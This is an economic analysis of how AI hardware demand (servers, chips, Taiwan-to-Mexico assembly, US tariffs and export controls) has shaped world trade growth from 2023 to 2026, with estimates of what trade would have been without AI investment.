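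Chips appear to make up only about a fifth of US imports of computer hardware and semiconductors. The technology site 3DTested, a weak source, puts these imports at over $450 billion in 2025, up 60%. Subtracting the $359 billion for computers leaves about $90 billion for chips.

Most AI processors probably enter the US on boards or in servers. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, four Federal Reserve economists (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) examined the ten-digit US code for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and found that recorded imports were far below what TSMC's output of Nvidia chips would imply. They also found that the US and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade in servers, boards and parts in July 2025. The US put most of it under 8471.50, the code for servers, while Taiwan put more under the codes for other units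 and parts. A researcher who used only the server code would get very different values from US and Taiwanese records of the same shipments.

World trade in servers, graphics cards and their parts (customs codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30) reached $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. The increase of about $107 billion contributed 0.9 percentage points of the 6.1% growth in goods trade in that half-year. This was roughly 15% of the growth, compared with 43% for the WTO's long list. The 15% figure is too low for AI hardware as a whole because the three codes leave out separately shipped chips, memory and network switches.

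US data also offer a check on prices. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Imports of goods* measures the same computer imports with price changes removed. They grew 90% between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, while the dollar value grew 93%:

1.93 ÷ 1.90 = 1.02

Prices rose only about 2%, so almost the whole increase was in quantity or quality. This supports the earlier estimate that quantities drove most of the growth before 2026, and it fits poorly with the IMF's finding that prices did. But the 2% covers finished machines and parts, not memory sold separately, which became much more expensive. 钛媒体's *14.8% 的 AI 商品，撑起全球贸易近半增量* cites a European Central Bank estimate that import prices for AI-related goods in general rose about 10% in 2025 and 20% to 30% in the first half of 2026, though the article is labelled AI-generated and deserves less weight.

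### Hyperscaler spending

The money comes mainly from a few American companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made roughly $150 billion in capital expenditures in 2023 and $230 billion in 2024. Goldman Sachs puts the total for five hyperscalers at $405 billion in 2025, according to 钛媒体. It expects American hyperscalers to spend $725 billion to $765 billion on AI in 2026, according to 冯.

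Between 2023 and 2025, hyperscaler spending rose by about $250 billion and US computer imports by about $220 billion. These totals don't show what share of the extra hyperscaler spending went to imports. Hyperscalers also pay for land, buildings, power equipment and data centers abroad, and other American buyers, such as specialist cloud companies and AI developers, import servers too.

Demand is also concentrated in a few companies. The market researcher Dell'Oro estimates that the four largest American cloud companies accounted for nearly half of the world's capital spending on data centers in 2025, according to Instrumental's *AI Data Centers Paid $6B+ In Tariffs In 2025*. The WTO expects world spending on AI infrastructure to grow by at least 30% in 2026, and market analysts expect another 10% to 20% in 2027. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US will spend more than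 $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026).

### North America's share of import growth

The WTO calls the United States the largest importer of both semiconductors and servers. Staiger told 冯 that North America had contributed nearly 19 percentage points to the growth in world imports of AI-enabling goods. He gave the figure while discussing the second quarter of 2026, and the base is presumably world imports of these goods a year earlier. Trade in them grew 67% in the first half of 2026. If the second quarter was similar, North America supplied a little over a quarter of the growth:

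19 ÷ 67 = 28%

If the second quarter was faster, at 80%, the share was 24%.

The 19 points are very unlikely to refer to 2025. If North America started with a fifth of world imports, its imports would have had to grow by 95% to contribute that much. The region's trade in these goods grew by 32%, according to the WTO's March data.

The US accounts for 28% of import growth, although 冯 reports that it accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of world spending on AI infrastructure. The gap comes from repeated counting. In the earlier example of a small server, customs offices recorded $79,000 of trade for a machine worth $30,000, so the final shipment was 38% of the total. An economy that bought 70% of all such servers would have 27% of recorded imports (0.70 × 0.38 = 0.27). The prices are invented, so the close match with 28% is a coincidence, but the example shows how a dominant buyer can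 have a modest share of imports.

Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, has made a similar calculation for the US alone. The US goods deficit in 2025 would have been about $194 billion, or nearly 16%, smaller if AI imports and exports had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). That is exactly the difference between his figures of $265 billion for AI imports and $71 billion, apparently for exports, so the $265 billion is probably the extra imports caused by faster growth, not all AI imports. It equals about a quarter of the $1 trillion rise in world trade in AI-enabling goods, though his list of goods may differ from the WTO's.

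Gross imports are almost as concentrated as gross exports. 钛媒体 cites WTO figures in which the ten largest traders had about 85% of exports of AI-enabling goods in 2025 and 80% of imports. But several economies are both major exporters and major importers because they buy parts and sell machines. The difference between supply and final demand is clear only when the parts they buy are excluded.

### Taiwan to Mexico to the United States

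Mexico's trade with Taiwan is the clearest case of importing in order to export. Mexican imports from Taiwan grew 169% in 2025 and 146% in the twelve months to June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Taiwan supplied 13.4% of Mexico's imports in those twelve months, up from 2.1% in 2019. Servers led the increase, at $28.4 billion, apparently over the same period.

Mexico then sells the finished machines to the United States. Its exports under heading 8471, which includes servers and laptops, rose 145% in 2025 to $85.4 billion, according to The Rio Times. The Mexican bank Banamex calls the country an "assembly platform" and notes that design and technological integration remain in Asia, as Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* reports.

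Where servers are assembled affects recorded world trade even if the number of servers stays the same. Suppose a Taiwanese company ships a board worth $25,000 to Mexico, where a factory builds it into a $30,000 server for an American data center. World imports rise by $55,000. If the company had assembled the same server in Taiwan and shipped it directly, imports would have risen by $30,000, which is $25,000 less.

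Moving assembly from China to Mexico has much less effect on total trade, because Chinese factories also imported many of the parts. That move was the larger change over the past decade. China supplied 60.4% of US purchases of computer equipment in 2017 but only 2% in the first half of 2026, when Taiwan supplied 36% and Mexico 34.5%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. The trade-law article *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026) puts Mexico's share at about 40%.

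WTO statistics include Mexico in North America. Some of the region's 19 points therefore come from counting Taiwanese goods twice, first when they enter Mexico and again when they enter the United States inside servers.

Malaysian packaging plants and Taiwanese server makers also import parts for the goods they export, and these purchases account for much of the growth in Asian imports. Asia's import volume was 14.6% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the WTO attributes much of the region's trade growth to AI-enabling goods traded within Asia, Xinhua reports.

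Malaysia is also a growing final buyer, because it hosts large data centers in Johor, next to Singapore. Customs records don't separate servers for those data centers from servers that Malaysian traders will sell abroad.

### China and export controls

China assembles the hardware and is also its second-largest final buyer. De Soyres and colleagues found that the United States and China drove the growth in imports of servers, graphics cards and parts in 2024. Chinese imports jumped again in early 2025, probably because buyers were stocking up, then fell in the second quarter amid trade tensions and restrictions on high-tech exports. American purchases made up for the decline.

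The restrictions began in October 2022, when the US government started to require licenses for exports of the most powerful AI processors and the machines used to make them. Nvidia designed weaker models for China that stayed under the limits, and the government tightened the limits in 2023. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, the model Nvidia was then selling in China, but allowed sales again that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider license applications for the H200, a stronger processor, case by case.

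These controls affect what kind of hardware China imports more than how much it imports. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American processors can still import memory, ordinary chips and older chipmaking machines. It may also buy more Chinese processors, which don't appear in import data, though their makers need imported equipment. It can also rent computing power in Malaysia, where customs offices record the servers as Malaysian imports. China's import figures therefore understate its demand for AI computing, and smuggled processors widen the gap by an unknown amount.

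### Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia

冯's range for the US share implies that all other economies together account for a quarter to a third of world spending on AI infrastructure. China is the largest of them, so the remaining economies account for little of the spending.

The European Union's imports of servers, graphics cards and parts have grown only slightly in recent years, according to de Soyres and colleagues. 冯 (2026) reports in *全球贸易保持韧性，是什么在支撑* that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, has warned that the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States 75%. The 75% closely matches an estimate based on Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers. De Soyres and colleagues, who use the same database, note that it covers only 10% to 20% of existing capacity and that its figures for China are a lower bound. The American share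 could therefore be lower than 75%, but Europe is still unlikely to be a major buyer.

Gulf states have announced enormous projects, but most of the hardware had not arrived by the end of 2025. That November, the US government approved exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for each company. At an assumed $50,000 per processor, including its share of the server, the 70,000 processors would cost $3.5 billion, equal to 1% of US computer imports in 2025. The war has since disrupted trade in the region, where import volume was 11.9% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua.

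India and Japan are also small buyers so far. Google plans to spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India, and Amazon plans to invest about $15 billion in cloud computing in Japan between 2023 and 2027. Each plan averages about $3 billion a year, including buildings, compared with hyperscalers' $405 billion worldwide in 2025.

The consultancy Oxford Economics estimates that total investment is growing at a double-digit rate in Thailand and 7% a year in Malaysia, according to 冯. These figures include chip factories, which supply the hardware, as well as data centers, which buy it. American hyperscalers are among the largest data center investors in all these countries, so demand is even more concentrated by company than by destination.

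### How US tariffs treat chips and servers

The United States raised tariffs on most goods in 2025 but largely exempted AI hardware. In April, days after announcing new tariffs on nearly every country, the government exempted customs codes that included chips, computers, computer parts and chipmaking machines. The exemption covered servers from Taiwan and Vietnam. The new tariffs did not apply to servers from Mexico, and those that qualified under the regional trade agreement also avoided a separate duty on Mexican imports. Older duties on Chinese goods remained, and equipment outside the exempt codes, such as many cables and cooling parts, could still face the new tariffs.

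Instrumental, which sells manufacturing software, estimates that importers paid over $6 billion in tariffs on AI data-center equipment in 2025. That equals less than 2% of the $359 billion of computer imports. The comparison is rough, because the $6 billion also covers other equipment and the $359 billion includes laptops. Still, few large groups of imports faced such a low rate that year.

The threat of tariffs still affected the timing of purchases. De Soyres and colleagues attribute part of the surge in AI-related imports in early 2025 to front-loading. Imports then stayed at about the same high level through July, which suggests that buyers were not merely ordering earlier.

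In January 2026 the US government imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced processors and products containing them, under a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The order exempted products imported for US data centers, repairs, research and several other uses. The tariff therefore applies mainly to processors that pass through the United States on their way to other countries, including H200s bound for China.

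This duty was still in force in April 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down many of the 2025 tariffs and the government replaced them under other laws. Wove's *Machine Learning Inference Card from Mexico*, a page from a tariff lookup tool, lists a 25% rate for an AI accelerator card and no additional general tariff. An importer who relied on that rate alone could overestimate the cost, because cards for American data centers are exempt. Officials were also due to report on data-center chips by July under the January order, so the exemption may have changed since.

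### Why imported servers add little to US GDP

GDP measures what an economy produces. Statisticians usually calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When an American company buys an imported server for $30,000, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. The trade deficit widens, but US GDP does not change. The GDP formula subtracts imports only to cancel spending on foreign goods that its other terms already include.

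Building the data center does add to US GDP. If a project spends $60 million on imported hardware and $40 million on American builders, electricians and suppliers, investment rises by $100 million and GDP by $40 million. American chip design also adds to GDP. If $12,000 of the server's price is Nvidia's margin, and statisticians record it as a US export, GDP rises by $12,000. The computing services that the server helps produce also count towards GDP in later years.

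US computer imports rose by about $160 billion in 2025, or half a percent of GDP, which raised investment without directly raising output. Oxford Economics, cited by 冯, estimates that US investment is growing about 3% a year but would be shrinking about 2% a year without AI. The gap between these rates overstates how much AI has added to US production, because part of the investment is spent on goods produced in Taiwan, Korea and other supplier economies.

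### The importers the IMF names

The United States is the only economy that the IMF clearly identifies as a source of demand for AI hardware. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* describes a shift in American purchases from China to other suppliers, but that shift covers imports in general. In October, Georgieva (2026) wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI was lifting demand and growth, especially in the United States and the Asian countries that supply hardware, and that hyperscalers were leading the investment.

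In one of the IMF's October scenarios, AI disappoints and investors lose confidence. US investment then falls, Asian exports suffer and world growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower, 凤凰网 reports. The IMF stresses that the scenario is not a forecast and gives no probability for it.

The IMF has been much more specific about exporters than importers. Its public remarks give no share for the United States or any other buyer comparable to the 62% of net trade for Korea and Taiwan. No chart title in the October IMF report names an importer, and Tenreyro's remark about the 8.3%, as reported, doesn't mention importers either. The IMF discusses Malaysia as a supplier but doesn't estimate how much of the hardware Malaysia imports stays there.

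## What trade would have been without AI demand

Without AI demand, global trade would probably have grown 6% to 7.5% between 2023 and 2025 instead of 8.3%. AI demand caused perhaps one or two of the 8.3 percentage points. AI-enabling goods contributed more than that, but trade in them would have grown somewhat anyway.

AI hardware's contribution to trade growth is calculated from the goods that crossed borders, so it doesn't measure how much growth AI demand caused. Measuring that would require comparing actual trade with what trade would have been without AI demand, which nobody can observe. Suppose a factory that exports $100 of phone chips switches to exporting $100 of AI chips. The contribution formula counts $100 of growth for AI chips and a $100 decline for phone chips, but total exports don't change.

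The argument that AI demand drove the rise in trade depends on three claims:

1. Trade in AI-enabling goods grew faster than other trade.
2. Companies bought these goods because they were investing in AI.
3. Without those orders, the workers, capital and chips would not have gone into other exports.

### Growth beyond the rest of trade

The WTO's figures support the claim that trade in AI-enabling goods grew faster than other trade. Between 2023 and 2025, trade in these goods grew 34% or 52% in dollars, depending on which list of AI-enabling goods is used, while trade in all other goods grew about 6%.

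If AI-enabling goods had grown only as fast as everything else, they would still have added something to world trade. The part of their contribution that needs a special explanation is:

extra growth = share of trade in 2023 × (growth of AI-enabling goods − growth of other trade)

Using the long list, we estimate that AI demand added 13% × (34% − 6%) = 3.6 percentage points to growth in the dollar value of goods trade. The short list gives 3.5 points. On either estimate, goods trade would have grown a little over 6% without AI demand, instead of 9.8%.

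The same formula works for the volume of goods and services. On the estimates made earlier, AI-enabling goods were 5.7% to 9.8% of all trade in 2023, and their quantity grew by roughly 40% on the short list and 29% on the long one:

5.7% × (40% − 6.4%) = 1.9 points

9.8% × (29% − 6.1%) = 2.2 points

Without AI demand, trade would have grown about 6.2% instead of 8.3%. If price increases made up half of the growth in AI-enabling trade, as the IMF's finding suggests they might have, AI demand added just under 1 percentage point, and trade would have grown about 7.4% without it.

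Comparing trade with its own trend gives a similar answer and doesn't require a list of AI goods. The World Bank economists find that trade stayed broadly in line with its 2010 to 2024 trend through 2024 and has been above it since. Two years of growth at the trend rate of roughly 3.3% would have raised trade by 6.7%, which is 1.6 points less than the actual rise. AI may not have caused all of that excess, or it may have caused more than that if tariffs and wars were holding trade back.

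### Whether AI investment created the demand

In the first three quarters of 2025, AI accounted for about 70% of investment growth in North America, according to the WTO. Housing's share averaged 30% during the boom of 2004 to 2007. The WTO's measure of AI investment covers all computers, communications equipment and software, so it includes office laptops and payroll systems.

AI-enabling goods' share of trade started to rise only after 2023, which is also consistent with AI demand having increased trade. But the rebound in ordinary electronics began at about the same time, and the WTO doesn't separate the two effects.

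Europe offers a rough way to separate AI demand from ordinary demand, because it has built relatively few AI data centers but still buys phones, cars and office computers. Europe's trade in AI-enabling goods added almost nothing to world trade growth in 2024 and grew 10.6% in 2025. If ordinary demand would have raised trade in these goods by about 11% everywhere over the two years, AI demand accounts for the other 23 points of the long list's 34% growth. On that assumption, the extra growth in goods trade falls from 3.6 points to 3.0.

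Europe is an imperfect comparison. Its economy was weak in 2024, so ordinary demand may have recovered faster elsewhere. But some European trade, including trade in ASML's machines, is itself due to AI. These errors are in opposite directions, and neither seems large enough to mean that ordinary electronics were the main source of growth.

### What the workers and factories would have done instead

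The claim about alternative uses is the hardest to test. If AI spending replaced other spending, trade could have grown just as much without it.

AI investment needs far more imports than most of the spending it might replace. The WTO cites research that puts the import content of AI investment and computer equipment at 70% to 90%. Investment in general has an import content of about 36%, household consumption 28%, government spending 12% and construction less than 2%. If a company spends $100 on AI hardware instead of an office building, imports rise by roughly $70 to $90, even though total investment hasn't changed.

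It is also unclear whether AI displaced much other investment in those years. The decline in US investment outside AI may mean that AI is crowding it out. The economist Ilian Mihov instead attributed the decline in other industries to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023. That rise came before most of the data center spending.

On the supply side, displacement depends on how busy the factories are. Memory makers did very badly in 2023, and a factory with idle machines can fill AI orders without giving up other sales. By late 2025 the big memory makers had sold their output for the following year, so more memory for servers increasingly meant less for phones. So displacement was probably small in 2024 and larger in 2026.

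The figures already account for most displacement of this kind. A chipmaker can switch fairly quickly from phone memory to AI memory, but not to cars or clothes, and the WTO's list includes both kinds of memory. When one replaces the other, the total for AI-enabling goods changes only by the difference in their value. The figures don't account for engineers or investors who would otherwise have gone into other export industries, but such shifts usually take longer than two years.

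AI also raises trade in ways that the contribution formula leaves out. For example, households spend some of their gains from higher share prices on imports. Oxford Economics estimates that AI has added 0.4 percentage points a year to US consumer spending, which comes to about $160 billion over two years. If 28% of that went on imports, it added $45 billion, or about 0.15% of world trade, which is small compared with the contribution of the hardware itself.

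Oxford Economics estimates that AI-related activity accounts for about half of world trade growth, and that the world economy would grow only about 2.2% in 2026 without AI. Both estimates are for the current boom, so the estimate of half doesn't contradict the lower share for 2023 to 2025.

### Recovery from 2023

According to the WTO, the volume of goods trade fell 0.9% in 2023. A rebound was likely with or without AI. By the earlier calculation, which assumed growth of 3% for that year, the low starting point in 2023 could explain up to 2.8 of the 8.3 percentage points.

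A rebound from the weak year probably explains much less of the rise. Trade had surged after the pandemic, and the World Bank economists find that even after the weak year it was "broadly in line" with its long-run trend. Trade therefore had little ground to make up, although that wording allows for a gap of perhaps a percentage point.

The regional pattern doesn't look much like a general recovery either. Europe's goods imports fell 4.9% in 2023, more than any other region's. They fell another 2.0% in 2024 and rose only 2.1% in 2025, which left them about 5% below their 2022 level. South America is a better example of a rebound. Its imports fell 3.9% in 2023 and then grew 17% in two years, but it is a small part of world trade.

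Recovery and AI demand overlap in electronics, where phone and laptop makers restocked while hyperscalers were buying servers. Adding separate estimates of their effects on trade would count some chips twice.

### Front-loading before the 2025 tariffs

The WTO's quarterly figures show a large rush to beat the tariffs in early 2025, which quickly reversed. The table gives contributions to year-on-year growth in the value of US goods imports, in percentage points.

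| 2025 | AI-enabling goods | All other goods |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | +4.9 | +20.2 |
| Second quarter | +4.8 | −4.1 |
| Third quarter | +4.1 | −6.6 |
| Fourth quarter | +7.9 | −11.4 |

US imports outside the AI list were 1.2% lower in 2025 than in 2024. Importers had mostly moved purchases from later in 2025 to the start of the year, so front-loading did little to raise the annual total. Much of the early surge was gold and medicine. AI-enabling goods grew in every quarter, which doesn't fit a one-time rush.

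Some of the extra goods must still have been in warehouses at the end of the year, since the WTO expected American inventories to soften the energy shock of 2026. If those stocks equaled 2% of a year's imports, they were worth about $70 billion, or 0.3% of world goods trade.

The first half of 2026 also helps to separate the effects of front-loading and AI investment. In March, the WTO expected both to be "absent or reduced" that year, as eTrade for all reports. Front-loading faded but AI investment did not, and world goods trade still grew 3.5% in the first half.

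### Trade rerouted through third countries

Tariffs can change trade totals even when demand stays the same. Suppose a Chinese company stops shipping $100 of goods straight to the United States and sends them through Vietnam instead. Customs offices in Vietnam record $95 coming in and $100 going out, so recorded trade almost doubles, although American buyers receive the same goods.

The Chinese company could also sell to an Indonesian buyer who used to buy from Vietnam, while the Vietnamese supplier sells to the United States. The trading partners change, but total trade stays the same. Economists often call the first case rerouting and the second redirection, though many writers use the words interchangeably.

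Box 1.1 of the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook*, "Where Did Displaced Trade Go?", charts the changes in trade by destination region and by sector. IANS's *IMF flags impact of US-China tariff war* (2026) reports that the IMF found tariffs had sharply reduced trade between the United States and China, but that companies in both countries had cushioned the loss by redirecting exports to other markets, particularly in Asia. In April the IMF had also described a temporary shift of Chinese exports to Europe.

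In *The Remains of the Trade*, Antras, Kulesza and Presbitero (2026) also found, using recent tariff changes and monthly trade data, that Chinese exports had moved from the United States to third countries. Researchers often test whether a tariff caused such a shift by comparing products with large and small tariff increases. If Chinese sales to third countries rose most for the products with the largest tariff increases, general growth in Chinese exports can't fully explain the shift.

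Redirection explains why tariffs did so little damage to world trade. Staiger told 冯 that some bilateral trade fell, but the economies involved traded more with others, so the overall volume held up. But redirection doesn't explain why trade grew faster than its trend, since a sale that moves from Los Angeles to Jakarta adds nothing to the total.

Rerouting adds to the total, but probably not much. US imports from China fell by $131 billion in 2025. If half of those goods had reached the United States through another country, they would have added about $65 billion to recorded trade, or 0.3%. The true figure is probably lower, because research by the WTO and other institutions, using value-added data up to 2024, found that indirect trade offset only a small share of the decline in direct trade.

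The trade economist Richard Baldwin (2026), in *2025 Trade*, gives China's rerouting a larger role. He argues that people have mistaken it for a geopolitical realignment of world trade. But his argument is about who trades with whom, and it could be right even if rerouting did not raise world trade by much.

The shift away from China also began long before trade accelerated. Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor examined more than 5,300 product categories and found that China's share of US imports fell from 21% in 2017 to 9% in mid-2025, according to *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains*, a summary from the American economic research organization NBER. If changing suppliers were enough to lift trade above its trend, trade should have risen above it years earlier.

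China's export drive is a stronger rival explanation. Its exports to the United States fell by $105 billion in 2025, but its exports to everyone else rose by $301 billion. The WTO concludes that the increase was more than goods diverted from the US market. Many Chinese factories had spare capacity and faced weak demand at home, so they cut prices and sold abroad. China's export volume grew 9.2% while the value grew only 5.5%. The country supplied about 30% of the year's growth in world export volume.

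That 30% and AI's share overlap, because China is the largest exporter of AI-related goods and sells many components to other Asian factories. Some cheap Chinese goods took sales from other exporters, which added nothing to world trade. Even so, Chinese price cuts may have raised the volume of trade by a sizable fraction of a percentage point. No published estimate separates their effect from that of AI demand.

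### Services and electric vehicles

Services contributed more to the 8.3% rise in trade than AI hardware did. Their volume grew 13.5% over the two years, and they make up about a quarter of trade, so they contributed around 3.4 percentage points. AI-enabling goods contributed 2.2 to 2.9 points.

Tourism contributed to the growth in services trade. The volume of travel services grew 27.2% in 2023, 11.7% in 2024 and 5.2% in 2025 as people resumed trips they had put off during the pandemic. Revisions to national data also raised the WTO's growth rates for services in 2023 and 2024. AI explains little of this growth, since computer services supplied only about a sixth of the two-year increase in the dollar value of services trade.

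Growth in services trade slowed in 2025, while growth in goods trade picked up. So services help explain why the two-year figure is as high as 8.3%, but not why trade rose above its trend in 2025.

冯 reports that UNCTAD listed electric vehicles and their supply chains, alongside AI, among the drivers of trade in the first half of 2026. The evidence that they drove trade growth from 2023 to 2025 is weak. The value of trade in automotive products fell 1% in 2024 and another 0.2% in the first eleven months of 2025. Exports of electric cars grew, but exports of other cars must have fallen by more.

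Batteries and chargers mostly fall under electrical machinery, so the automotive figures exclude most of them. They may have contributed to the growth in "other machinery". Many of the electric cars replaced petrol cars that would also have crossed a border, so they added less to total trade than the value of their sales.

### What the WTO's forecasts reveal

In March, the WTO's economists forecast trade for 2026 both with and without continued strength in AI, which allows a rough test of AI's effect. Their baseline assumed that growth in AI-enabling trade would slow.

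| Growth in goods trade volume, 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| March baseline | 1.9% |
| AI trade as strong as in 2025 | 2.4% |
| Energy prices stay high | 1.4% |
| Both | about 1.9% |
| October forecast | 3.9% |

The WTO's Johanna Hill told Yicai that both scenarios had come true. Their effects should have canceled out under the WTO's March estimates, leaving growth at about 1.9%. The October forecast is two percentage points higher, so either AI trade was much stronger than in the strong scenario or something else also went better than expected.

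AI trade was certainly stronger than the scenario assumed, because the scenario had 2025 repeating itself and growth in value instead roughly doubled. On the short list, AI-enabling goods were about 10.5% of goods trade in early 2025, so they could account for the whole two-point upgrade if their quantity grew 19 percentage points faster than the WTO had assumed in March. Their quantity grew by an estimated 25% to 42% in the first half of 2026, up from 17% to 20% a year earlier. A 19-point gap is therefore possible but not certain, particularly since the upper estimates assume that other trade shrank.

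The changes by region also point to AI as the largest cause, but not the only one. According to 潘, the WTO raised its forecast for Asian export growth in 2026 from 3.5% in March to nearly 10% by October. It also raised its forecasts for North American and African exports, from a little over 1% to nearly 6%, and AI hardware can't explain much of the African figure. Energy suppliers outside the Gulf had increased their exports to help replace lost Gulf supply. Keaten reports that liquefied gas exports from the Middle East fell 47% in the first half, while the world total fell only about 1%.

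Faster economic growth doesn't explain the upgrade, because the WTO cut its forecast for world GDP growth from 2.8% to 2.6% over the same months. A lower starting point may explain a little of it, because the WTO also revised down growth in 2025, which could add up to 0.4 points to growth in 2026 if the later figures did not fall as well.

Forecasts for 2025 had also been too low. In August 2025 the WTO forecast trade growth of 0.9% for the year, and in October it forecast 2.4%. It later attributed the better result to demand for AI-related goods. But it had also overestimated the damage from tariffs, so AI demand is only one possible reason the forecasts were too low.

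### If AI investment fell

The WTO and the IMF both expect a fall in AI investment to reduce trade through two main channels. The direct channel is hardware imports. If imports make up 70% to 90% of AI investment, a $100 billion cut would reduce final buyers' imports by $70 billion to $90 billion. Recorded trade would fall further because parts cross several borders. In the earlier example, canceling one $30,000 server removes $79,000 of recorded trade.

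A fall in AI shares would also affect trade by reducing household wealth. Semiconductor companies make up almost a fifth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the WTO says the market has not been this concentrated since the 1960s. In the mid-1990s, the largest industries each made up about 8%. Many households own funds that track the index, so they would lose money even if they never chose to invest in AI. They would then spend less, including on imports.

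The total value of American shares also rose from 132% of US output in 2001, during the dot-com bust, to 226% at the start of 2026, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). A 10% fall in share prices would therefore destroy wealth equal to about 23% of a year's output, compared with 13% in 2001.

Debt could make both effects worse. Oxford Economics estimates that AI-related bond sales could reach $500 billion in 2026, about 40% of the supply of bonds longer than ten years. According to 潘, the IMF warns in its October report on financial stability that high borrowing and concentrated holdings could amplify a fall in AI asset prices. Companies with no connection to AI might then find it harder to borrow.

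In the IMF's October 2025 scenario, a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter credit lowered world output growth by 0.4 percentage points, compared with up to 1.3 points in the October 2026 scenario. The difference may be partly due to the boom's growth over the year, but the scenarios probably also make different assumptions about investment and credit.

Neither figure measures trade. The WTO's October report describes the channels but does not estimate the total loss. AI-enabling goods were just under 15% of goods trade in the first half of 2026, so if their value fell by a fifth, goods trade would fall by about 3%. This rough estimate covers only the hardware and leaves out the effects of weaker consumer spending and tighter credit.

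Services trade would also have been lower without AI demand. Barbara D'Andrea, who heads the WTO's work on services statistics, told Yicai that the effect is hard to quantify because companies also buy computer services for other reasons, such as cybersecurity.

Staiger sees no sign of an imminent slowdown, because surveys of new orders at technology companies point to growth in Asia, Europe and the United States. But he warns that slower AI investment could slow trade. His team expected a slowdown in March, so the timing is hard to predict.

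### Why concentration matters

Tenreyro stressed that the AI supply chain is concentrated, probably because concentration makes falls in demand and interruptions in supply more damaging. If hyperscalers cut their orders, a few exporters would absorb most of the loss. Chips made up 49% of Korea's exports in October 2026, so a one-fifth fall in their value would cut Korea's total exports by about 10%, a much steeper drop than a 3% fall in world goods trade.

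An AI downturn could also come while energy is still expensive. Xinhua reports that the economies the IMF identifies as the strongest performers in 2026 have close ties to the AI hardware supply chain and little exposure to the energy shock. The IMF assumes that the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil, will reopen only in March 2027. If AI demand fell before then, Korea would lose the chip exports that have outweighed its expensive energy imports.

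An interruption in supply would be harder to work around than the one in the Gulf. Other producers could make up for part of the crude oil that the Middle East did not export, but no other company could replace even a quarter of TSMC's advanced processors within a few months. A server can't ship without its processors, so orders for the memory, boards and switches that go with them would also stall, including those from factories thousands of miles away.

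The trade credit insurer Atradius warns that this dependence on a few companies and countries exposes whole regions and industries to political conflict and shortages (Gonçalves, 2026, *Highly concentrated trade flows pose growing risks to AI supply chain*). Atradius attributes around a third of trade growth in 2025 to AI-enabling goods, compared with the WTO's estimate of 42%. UNCTAD likewise says that growth concentrated in AI products has made trade more vulnerable to outside shocks (republished by SUFE as *AI-driven trade boom masks broader slowdown*).
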